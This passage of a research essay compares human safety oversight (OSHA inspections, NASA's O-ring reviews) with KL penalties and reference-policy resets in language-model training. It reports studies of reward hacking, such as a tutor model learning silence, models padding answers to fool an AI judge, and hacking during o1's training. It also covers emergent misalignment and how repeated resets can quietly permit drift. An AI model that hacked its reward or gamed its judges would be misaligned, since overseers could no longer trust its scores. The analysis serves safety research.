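The lottery also allowed the researchers to separate the effect of an inspection from the effect of the threat of one. Workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff were much more likely to be inspected than those just below it, but among workplaces that were never inspected, being above the cutoff made no difference to injuries. Managers did not know they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so this is weak evidence against deterrence in general. It does suggest that an outside reviewer has to visit to have an effect.

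### From common injuries to rare disasters

These studies were possible because workplace injuries are common. In the federal experiment, the comparison workplaces averaged more than four serious injuries a year each. Even with thousands of workplaces, the researchers could only just detect the effect. If a reform had cut the shuttle's risk by the same 9 per cent, from 1 in 57 to about 1 in 62, NASA would have needed roughly 100,000 flights before the reform and as many after it to detect the change reliably.

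It is also doubtful that remedies that reduce injuries always reduce disasters. BP's injury rate was falling while its refineries became more dangerous. ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2* describes a study by the research organisation RAND of a California rule that requires employers to have an injury prevention programme. Injuries fell by about 20 per cent at workplaces that inspectors had cited for breaking specific parts of the rule, but RAND found no evidence that deaths at work had fallen across the state after the rule came in. The comparison is imperfect, since most workplaces in the state never received such a citation, but it is a reason not to assume that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths.

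The inspectors also had an easier task than a shuttle reviewer, because they compared a workplace with a written rule and could fine the owner for a missing guard or a blocked exit. NASA's managers had formally accepted the burned O-rings, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would have found little wrong. The experiments therefore support one part of the case for outside review, that a visit from someone with authority can change how people work for several years. They offer much less support for boards that can only advise, and hardly any for dissent channels or re-baselining, which nobody has tested in this way.

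Organisations could learn more than they do about whether a remedy works. A new audit team cannot visit every shipyard or hospital at once, so managers could choose the first sites by lot and compare them with the rest, as OSHA did almost by accident. They would need to count something more frequent than disasters, such as how often faults return after being declared fixed. The count should come from people who do not benefit from a low number, unlike NASA's tank engineers, who benefited from a low count of their waivers after Columbia.

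Testing the reviewers directly might be better still. An organisation could take an old waiver request that engineers now know was unsound, change the names and dates, and submit it alongside real ones. If the reviewers approved it, their managers would find out within weeks, without waiting for an accident. Such a test can only use mistakes that somebody has already recognised, but NASA could have used the old O-ring waiver to test the people who accepted the foam loss in 2002.

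## Does tying a model to a reference policy prevent drift in training?

There is better evidence about the KL penalty than about safety boards, because people who train AI models can run the same training with and without a safeguard and compare the results. NASA could not repeat the 1980s with stricter reviews to find out whether they would have saved Challenger. The penalty also has an advantage over the O-ring reviews, where the standard kept changing. As long as developers leave the reference policy alone, they measure every departure from the same saved copy of the model throughout training.

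But the penalty only discourages departures from the fixed reference policy. Training still favors a departure that earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

### The price of a departure

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives to an answer y, q(y) the probability that the model in training gives to it, and r(y) its proxy reward. Training tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

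J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The number β sets how heavily departures from the reference policy count. The second sum is the divergence, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the model favours answers that the reference rarely gives.

Exactly one policy maximises this objective. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

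g(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why, rearrange this formula to get r(y) = β ln( g(y) / p(y) ) + β ln Z, and substitute that for the reward in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves:

J(q) = β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / g(y) )

The remaining sum is the divergence of q from g, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so g is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

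Suppose there are only two possible answers, an honest one and one that hacks the reward. The reference policy gives the hacking answer 1 per cent of the time, that answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the honest one's, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The extra reward multiplies the weight of the hacking answer by e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148, so its weight rises from 0.01 to 1.48, against 0.99 for the honest answer. After rescaling, the best policy hacks about 60 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the reference policy is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.99), or about 2.1 nats, so the penalty is 0.21, while the average reward rises by almost 0.30. Training that successfully optimises this objective therefore produces a policy that hacks most of the time, even with the penalty fully in force.

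The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Hacking answers under the best policy | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

A developer who does not know how much extra reward a hack can earn cannot tell in advance which row applies. Even a model that always hacked would be only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference.

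The formula depends only on the reference probability and the reward, so a β high enough to hold the hack to 2.7 per cent would also hold an equally rare and equally rewarded improvement to 2.7 per cent. The penalty therefore protects against bad answers only to the extent that the reference policy already makes them rarer than good ones. If the reference policy gave the hack one time in a million, the best policy with β at 0.1 would hack only about 0.015 per cent of the time.

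*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check of the answer. It also notes that the algorithms developers use only approximate this objective, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than it predicts where a particular run will end.

### How far can a model safely move?

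The usual argument for the penalty is that a proxy reward is most reliable for answers like those it was built on, so a model that stays close to the reference should get mostly accurate scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how quickly the scores become unreliable. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The proxy score kept rising, but the large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell.

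They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, true quality followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. Quality on this curve peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

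Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, a model's true quality depended on how far it had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the KL penalty. Adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It let the model earn a higher proxy score at a given distance, but brought no measurable gain in true quality. The researchers warned that the finding could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a model moves but does not improve its true quality at a given distance.

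They also found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. They pointed out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially with little divergence.

How far a model can safely move also depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived the relationship for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. The achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. They then ran an experiment like Gao's with a much larger judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula fitted the results very closely.

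Developers should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons they collect. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. This rule is more useful than most advice on setting the penalty because developers can count comparisons but cannot observe the true reward. However, it applies only to rewards learned from comparisons, and it gives the rate at which the limit should grow, not a safe limit for a particular model.

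### When a small divergence is no protection

All this assumes that enormous errors in the reward are extremely rare. If they are not rare enough, the distribution of errors has a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, with a heavy enough tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and may be no more useful than the model the developers started with. Suppose one answer in a million earns a mistaken reward of 1,000. A model that gave such answers one time in a thousand would raise its average reward by about 1, at a divergence of only 0.006 nats. If one answer in a trillion earned a mistaken reward of a million, the model could get the same gain at a divergence of about 0.00001 nats.

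The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. They then searched for strange inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by only about 0.03. They also proved that a KL penalty can give good results when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, although they doubted that real errors are unrelated to it. A developer can avoid the problem by capping the reward, which seems an easy precaution.

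A different weakness comes from the reference policy, which is often a model trained to imitate human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy that stays close to an imitator of people may still act differently from people. In a new situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions that the people it learned from would never take, because its training data does not exclude them. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common. They proved that after a simple event with no precedent in the data, a policy can get almost the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. Their proof concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build, so they also ran an experiment.

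Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The scoring program treated an empty reply as neutral and gave it half the maximum reward. When divergence from the reference model was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this less consistently. A second model, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat version 89 per cent of the time. Ten nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence even that often.

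Most of the divergence from the reference policy came from the first few empty replies. The reference never changed, but it predicts each reply from the conversation so far, so after several empty replies another one was no longer unlikely. A frozen reference can therefore still allow something like a baseline shift within a single conversation. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations, but the average divergence per word was lower, so a developer who tracked only that average could have thought the model was behaving better.

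The researchers suggested replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one. It would give an action no more than the lowest probability assigned by any plausible account of the human's behaviour, and would ask for help when those accounts disagreed. This would solve the problem in theory, but they did not know how to build a practical version.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found a problem that looks even more like incremental drift. The researchers trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A program could stay close to the reference policy at each decision, giving only slightly less insulin, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty compares actions, so it missed most of this. The researchers instead compared the states the two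 policies reached, in this case the patient's glucose levels.

On the measure of the patient's health, where scores closer to zero are better, the reference policy scored −72,600. Training without any penalty lowered the score to −599,000. Training with the usual KL penalty on actions prevented this collapse but scored −73,400, no better than the reference. Penalising differences in the states reached as well as the actions gave −48,900, fairly close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. In all five test settings, which included traffic control and a chatbot, the action penalty avoided the worst results of training without a penalty, but it left more room for improvement in some settings than in others.

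The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt. They can differ once a model acts over many steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues expected the difference to matter for models that use tools or hold long conversations. Their method is harder to apply, however, because developers have to train a separate network to estimate how the states differ.

### Tests against emergent misalignment

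More recent experiments have used the penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. The fine-tuning is usually supervised, meaning the model learns to copy example answers, so emergent misalignment can occur without a proxy reward to hack. The penalty works the same way here, by discouraging departures from the original, well-behaved model.

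Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful examples from four fields. They then asked it general questions, and also questions from the field it had trained on. An automated judge counted the misaligned answers:

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
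|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90 per cent in every field. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the results were consistent across fields and similar in a larger model. This is good evidence that tying a model to a trustworthy reference can stop a narrow change from spreading.

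The researchers wanted a defence that would let the model learn its narrow task, even an undesirable one, without changing in other ways. But the last two columns show that the KL penalty also suppressed the narrow behaviour, by about 30 to 60 per cent. This happened because the penalty applied to every departure from the original model.

The penalty could also prevent harmless learning. The researchers invented an algebra exercise in which the symbols for operations such as addition and multiplication swapped meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30 to 38 per cent of the problems right. With the penalty, it got 1 per cent or less, the same as before training. On ordinary mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66 per cent to 91 per cent without the penalty and to 88 per cent with it. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had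 probably seen little of, it scored 45 per cent with the penalty and 42 per cent without it.

The difference between the algebra and Faroese results probably depends on what the model had learned before. It already strongly favored the usual meaning of a plus sign, so the correct answers to the new exercise had very low probability under the reference policy, and the penalty made them hard to learn. In Faroese, it may have had fewer strong predictions to unlearn. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

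The protection may also last only as long as the penalty is applied. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaczér and colleagues summarise, confirmed that KL regularisation suppresses emergent misalignment, but found that a small amount of further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. They also found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to a model than misalignment in a single field, and is more stable. That may be why the protection fails so quickly, since without the penalty ordinary training would move towards the easier solution. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns had the same weakness. A company that fine-tunes customers' models on its own computers can apply the penalty every time, but it cannot ensure this for a model that people can download and train themselves.

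All these percentages need some caution, because a defence that works well on one set of examples may do less well on another that looks almost the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the example answers. With answers of matched length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

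### More selective penalties

The KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, so researchers have tried penalising only the departures that matter. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched a misaligned model for features that caused bad behaviour when strengthened and reduced it when weakened. They chose 20 and fine-tuned the original model again, penalising it only if those features moved in the harmful direction. Across six fields, this cut emergent misalignment by 93 per cent and performance on the narrow task by only about 4 per cent. For a similar loss of performance, it prevented more misalignment than the KL penalty did.

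When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for longer, though, the misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. The model seemed to be producing the same behaviour through features they had not blocked, so their narrow penalty depends on finding every route to that behaviour. They showed this only for their own method. The KL penalty may be harder to get around because it covers all of a model's outputs on the training examples, but it also blocks useful learning.

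A developer can also apply the KL penalty only to prompts where safety is at stake. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 safety examples, leaving the model freer to change on the customer's task. When harmful examples made up 5 to 25 per cent of the customer's data, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave harmful answers to 49 per cent of dangerous requests on average, compared with 4 per cent for SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task was almost the same. The penalty does not account for the whole improvement, because SafeGrad also removed the part of each training update that worked against safety. The method also requires someone to know in advance what dangerous requests look like.

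Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, kept the proxy reward but changed how they measured distance from the original model. They agree that the usual penalty reduces reward hacking, but argue that it restricts the model too much by acting on the probability of each word. Hacked answers stood out from the original model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, so they penalised those outliers and let the wording vary more freely. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a KL penalty that weakens as training goes on, to try to stop a model from picking up another model's traits through apparently unrelated training data. Here too, there was a trade-off between suppressing the trait and learning the task.

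Kaczér and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, which was to mix ordinary, well-behaved examples into the harmful training data. They chose the examples that misaligned models predicted least accurately. Adding only 5 per cent cut general misalignment by about 94 per cent on average, slightly more than the KL penalty did, and the model still learned its narrow task and the swapped algebra. It gave more incoherent answers than a model trained with the KL penalty, but fewer than one trained with no defence. For a company offering fine-tuning, mixing in such examples looks like a better default than the KL penalty, at least against the kinds of bad data tested.

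### Dropping the penalty for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have questioned whether they need the penalty. They often train these models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The models also have to move far from their starting point to learn to reason at length, and the penalty discourages this. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) cites four earlier works that argue for removing the penalty.

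NVIDIA disagreed in its own case because it thought the argument applied mainly to raw models that had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason step by step. It was training a small model that could already do both, and found that a penalty helped keep training stable. Without enough restraint, such a model can settle early on a narrow range of answers and stop exploring. NVIDIA set β at 0.0001, and its model improved by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 on logic puzzles.

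A penalty this small offers very little protection against reward hacking. In the two-answer example, a model that always gave the hacking answer would diverge from the reference policy by 4.6 nats, which at this β is a penalty of less than 0.0005 of reward. Training algorithms scale rewards and penalties differently, so the comparison is rough, but a successful hack would clearly still gain more reward than it lost. During NVIDIA's third training run, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. The penalty did not prevent this, so the company changed the reward. Later in training, even this small penalty could hold back learning, so NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference policy with a more recent copy of the model.

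The two sides disagree less about safety than it may seem, since NVIDIA defended the penalty mostly as a way to keep the model learning. If Gao and colleagues were right that the penalty acts like stopping training early, a developer with a sound reward may lose little by dropping the penalty and monitoring the results. This argument is weakest in assuming that the reward is sound. A program that checks code with a set of tests can pass code written only to satisfy those tests, and Kaczér and colleagues note reports of reward hacking during the training of o1, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

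Published practice in 2026 is mixed. Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence from a reference policy as the consensus recipe for training on human preferences. When training on tasks with checkable answers, researchers often use a very small divergence penalty or none, as Kaczér and colleagues did in their ordinary mathematics training. Much less is public about the settings the largest developers use for their best models.

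Without the KL penalty, the algorithm NVIDIA used, like most of its kind, still limits how much each update can change the model. But it measures that change from the model just before the update, so it doesn't limit how far the model can move over many updates.

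## What happens when the reference policy is moved?

Early in training, a model is close to its reference policy, so the KL penalty is small and almost any gain in reward outweighs it. As the model moves away, each further step increases the penalty by more. Eventually the extra penalty cancels the extra reward, and learning stalls. Engineers can restart it with a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained. The measured divergence then drops to zero, although the model has not changed.

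The penalty restrains a hack and an improvement equally if both are equally rare under the reference policy, so whether a reset is a good idea depends on what the penalty was restraining.

### Why NVIDIA moved the reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA describes eight successive training runs on one small model, which took about 16,000 hours of GPU time. NVIDIA moved the reference because the KL term could "increasingly dominate the loss" late in training. Several times, engineers reset the reference and restarted the optimiser, which uses a memory of recent updates to decide the next one. They did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when the divergence jumped.

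Towards the end of the first run, the validation scores became unstable. When NVIDIA kept training without a reset, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, a second run with the same settings improved steadily. Restarting the optimiser may explain some of this improvement, and later resets came with other changes, such as sampling twice as many answers to each problem. The validation set covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and a logic puzzle, so it could reveal a loss of skill, but it wasn't designed to detect new bad habits.

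*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger, theoretical reason to reset. It shows that a model's average reward can rise while its best answer becomes rarer. The model learns only from answers it produces, so once it has almost stopped producing the best one, it can hardly learn to prefer it. In the paper's example, the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Basic reinforcement learning then drives that probability almost to zero, and recovery takes an exponentially large number of steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model does not help, because a penalty weak enough to let the model end up near the best policy is too weak to prevent this.

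Resets let engineers use a strong penalty in every round and still reach the best policy through a series of short moves. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training among the methods that use resets, and show that the method behind the Kimi models does something equivalent. But in their proofs, "best" means earning the most of whatever reward the developers supply. If that reward has a flaw, resets are also an efficient way to reach the policy that exploits it.

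### Five small steps

With a fixed reference, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability, p(y), by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales. After a reset, that policy becomes the new reference, so the next round multiplies by e^(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds, with k − 1 resets between them, the result is:

g(y) = p(y) e^(k r(y)/β) / Z

A single round with β divided by k would have produced the same policy. The formula assumes that every round reaches its best policy and that the reward stays the same throughout.

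In the two-answer example with β at 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of the hacking answer by e, or about 2.7:

| Round | Hacking answers | Nats from that round's reference | Nats from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.1 |

After five rounds, the model hacks as often as it would have if β had been set to 0.1 from the start, although the training settings still list β as 0.5. After ten rounds, it hacks 99.6 per cent of the time.

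No round moves the model more than about 0.12 nats from that round's reference. The five rounds total only 0.31 nats, but the final policy is 2.1 nats from the original, so adding up the rounds doesn't reveal the problem either. If the penalty were measured from the original, a policy that hacks 60 per cent of the time would incur a penalty of 1.05 for about 0.30 of extra reward, so training would never settle there. When the reference moves each round, the five penalties total only 0.16.

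This is exactly the baseline shift seen in the O-ring reviews. Suppose a developer checks the hacking rate after every round and allows it to rise to at most three times its previous level. All five rounds pass, and the ratio between successive rates falls each time, from 2.7 to 1.7. If the limit were instead three times the original 1 per cent, the second round would already fail.

### Resets can still improve the true reward

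*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether resets are only an indirect way of weakening the penalty, as the formula suggests, and found that they do more than that.

They trained four small language models to summarise Reddit posts. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for true quality, and the language models trained against a weaker one. The researchers reset the reference every 200 steps and tried several values of β for each method. They then counted how often the larger model preferred a trained model's summary to one supplied with the data:

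| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a great deal and made little difference to the fourth. None of the fixed values of β tested on the smaller Pythia model matched the resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by two in the second round, by three in the third, and so on. By the formula, this schedule should lead to the same policies as resetting. It did clearly better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

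In another comparison, they set β at 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without them, which are equivalent after five rounds under the formula. By about step 1,200, the two models had similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher true reward. The formula was therefore roughly right about the proxy reward but did not predict the difference in true reward.

Ackermann and colleagues think the explanation is how training reaches a high score. A reward model's mistakes often form sharp peaks, where an answer scores highly but a slightly different one does not. At the start of each round, the proxy reward rose quickly and training was unstable. If training continued after the reward had levelled off, the model settled into a flatter region, where small changes to the model barely affected the score and the weaker reward model agreed better with the larger one. The reset then tied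 the model to this more reliable region, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original would have let it move away. Longer rounds worked better, which fits this account, but they needed more computing.

This is good evidence against treating every reset as a mistake, but the test measured only one quality. The larger reward model judged summaries, so a model could have scored higher while changing in ways nobody measured.

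The advantage also did not carry over reliably to a second task, general instruction-following. Resetting the reference gave win rates of 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent for models of increasing size, compared with 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent with a fixed reference.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried to get the benefit of flat regions directly. Their method, gradient regularisation, needs no reference policy. It penalises the steepness of the reward, meaning how sharply a small change in the model's parameters would change the expected score. On the instruction task it beat the KL penalty at every model size, by less than two percentage points for the two smaller models and by 6.4 points for the largest (59.2 against 52.8 per cent).

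The difference was larger when a language model marked the answers to school mathematics problems. This judge could see the correct answer, but the model in training could still fool it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters initially solved 37.5 per cent of the problems. Training with no safeguard reduced this to 1.9 per cent, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 55.5 per cent and with gradient regularisation to 67.8 per cent. In a similar run, a smaller model trained without a safeguard had learned to get higher marks from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers had not tuned the strength of either safeguard for these problems, so the KL penalty might do better with a well-chosen β.

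Gradient regularisation steers training away from sharp errors in the reward, but a reward can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, as might happen with a judge that always overrates long answers. The researchers saw no such case in their experiments, but warned that their method could encourage reward hacking if one arose. If resets also work by finding flat regions, they would be no safer, because each reset would tie the model more firmly to the error.

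### Keeping a tie to the original

Developers can use both references at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise departures from both the original model and the current one. The original model's share of the penalty is α, a number between 0 and 1, and the current model's share is 1 − α.

They prove that the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for moving away from a blend of the two models. The blend weights each answer by its probability under the original model to the power α times its probability under the current model to the power 1 − α. The blend changes as the current model learns, but the original model keeps pulling it back.

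That pull limits how far repeated rounds can go. Once the model stops changing, its divergence from the current copy is zero, and only the penalty for diverging from the original remains, with a strength of α times β. In the two-answer example with β at 0.5, an α of 0.5 would keep the hacking rate below about 6.9 per cent however many rounds followed. With α at 0.2 the limit is 60 per cent, and with α at 0.1 it is 99.6 per cent. A small α may therefore set the limit too high to be useful, and an α of zero sets no limit.

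He and colleagues first added the double penalty to PPO, a standard training algorithm, and trained a model to give helpful answers. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for ordinary PPO. They then built the same idea into a simpler algorithm and tested it on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting models beat the original model in 92.4 per cent of comparisons on average, against 85.2 per cent for the best established method. Most of that lead came from summaries, and the two methods were nearly equal on harmlessness. Because the second comparison also changed the training algorithm, the PPO result is better evidence for the double penalty.

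In the test most relevant to drift, they varied α. As they reduced it, the model scored better and wrote longer answers. At zero, which left no tie to the original model, it began to hack the reward. Its answers became needlessly long, and 8 per cent never ended properly. Even a weak tie to the original seems to have been worth keeping, although the test covered only one task and one kind of hack.

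Some methods for training image generators use a similar arrangement. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) penalizes drift from a moving reference and adds a penalty for drift from the fixed initial model, because the model could otherwise start to produce images that its reward model scores incorrectly. *SIFR* (2026), a method for a related type of generator, uses a moving average of recent models as its reference. It also has an optional frozen reference with its own limit, which is off by default.

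### When moving the reference is harmless

Moving the reference is fairly safe when developers can check what they want directly and the reference serves only to prevent sudden changes in the model. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. A model that changed too quickly could learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalised departures from a reference that they updated regularly. On school mathematics problems, one model's answers were 22 per cent shorter than those of a model trained without the incentive to be brief, and both got 91.1 per cent right. A program checked the answers, so a loss of accuracy would have been obvious.

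Moving the reference can also be harmless when the developers intend the model to change a great deal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained models that normally reasoned in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. The original reference slowed the switch, so they reset it whenever the KL term in the training loss exceeded 0.2. As a general rule this would be alarming, because developers would stop measuring a model's distance from its starting point just when that distance had grown too large. But Wang and colleagues tested the trained models directly. Their larger model reasoned almost entirely in the requested language, and on one set of problems in English it scored 45.0 per cent, close to the 46.1 per cent of a model trained only to answer correctly.

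Another possible safeguard is to update the reward, which the formula assumes is fixed. Ackermann and colleagues note that developers can do this during training with new judgements of the current model's answers, though it can be expensive. If, after the second round of the two-answer example, a corrected reward favoured the honest answer by 0.5, the third round would reduce hacking from 6.9 to 2.7 per cent instead of raising it to 17 per cent. Resetting the reference without rechecking the reward is much riskier.

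### What to measure against the original

Developers who reset the reference can keep the original model and continue to measure divergence from it, even if they no longer penalise that divergence. In the two-answer example, this would show 2.1 nats after five rounds instead of 0.12. They should measure it on answers that the trained model writes, because, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, the reverse calculation, on answers from the original model, can be much less sensitive to new behaviour. If the original model gives some answer one time in a million and the trained model gives it one time in ten, the divergence is about 1.06 nats when measured on the trained model's answers and about 0.11 when measured on the original's.

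A large divergence does not prove harm, as the change of reasoning language shows, and a model with a small divergence can still have a rare but serious fault. Developers therefore also need to give both models the same test questions and compare their behaviour. In the two-answer example, they would compare the new hacking rate with the original 1 per cent. For a chatbot, the tests might measure how long its answers are, how often it fails to stop, and how it responds to dangerous requests. Developers should set a limit on acceptable change before training starts and keep it the same when they move the reference.

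At least one of these measurements should be independent of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The tests also have to be large enough to trust, since the ranking in one of Verma's comparisons was different on 500 examples than on 36. If the results are bad, engineers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the reset, provided they kept one.

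## Can training have its own independent judge, dissent channel and outside reviewer?

A reference policy preserves a standard, but organisations ask more than that of their safety remedies. The better ones also bring in information that managers lack, refuse permission, and hold out when everybody wants a different answer. A reference policy does much less:

| Task | Example from an organisation | Does a reference policy do it? |
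|---|---|---|
| Bring in new information | A laboratory employee at Tacoma noticed altered test cards | No, the saved copy never learns anything new |
| Hold a fixed standard | France checks old reactors against the rules that apply to them | Yes, until someone resets it |
| Refuse permission | The US Navy keeps uncertified submarines out of deep water | No, it only makes a departure costly |
| Withstand pressure | A SUBSAFE programme manager cannot waive a requirement alone | Only if the training team lets it, because that team sets β |

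There is still a strong case that the roles match. A frozen reference policy rules out the mistake of the O-ring reviews because the standard cannot move with current practice. Training compares the model with the same baseline thousands of times in one run, without relying on a reviewer who could get tired. Moving the reference does shift the baseline, but anyone can check that shift with a calculator. The penalty for departing from the reference has also passed kinds of experiments that no safety board has faced. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, suppressed misalignment without having to specify beforehand what it would look like.

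The case against treating a reference policy as an independent judge is that it cannot supply new facts, as the 1977 test of the booster joint did when it showed engineers that the analysis was wrong. If the reward has a flaw that nobody knew about when training began, the reference policy contains no warning of it. An engineer with technical authority would at least ask why the model's answers were changing.

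NVIDIA's own engineers controlled the penalty, since they set β and decided when to reset the reference. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the method doesn't require anyone without a stake in the score to agree to those choices. Lawrence Mulloy was in the same position when he waived his own launch constraint.

The case against seems stronger, because a reference policy is a good equivalent of a written requirement but not of the people who guard it. A company could add those people, for example by having a separate team set β and approve resets, but then much of the protection would come from the team. Developers have tried some closer counterparts to a technical authority, a dissent channel and an outside board.

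### A judge that takes no part in training

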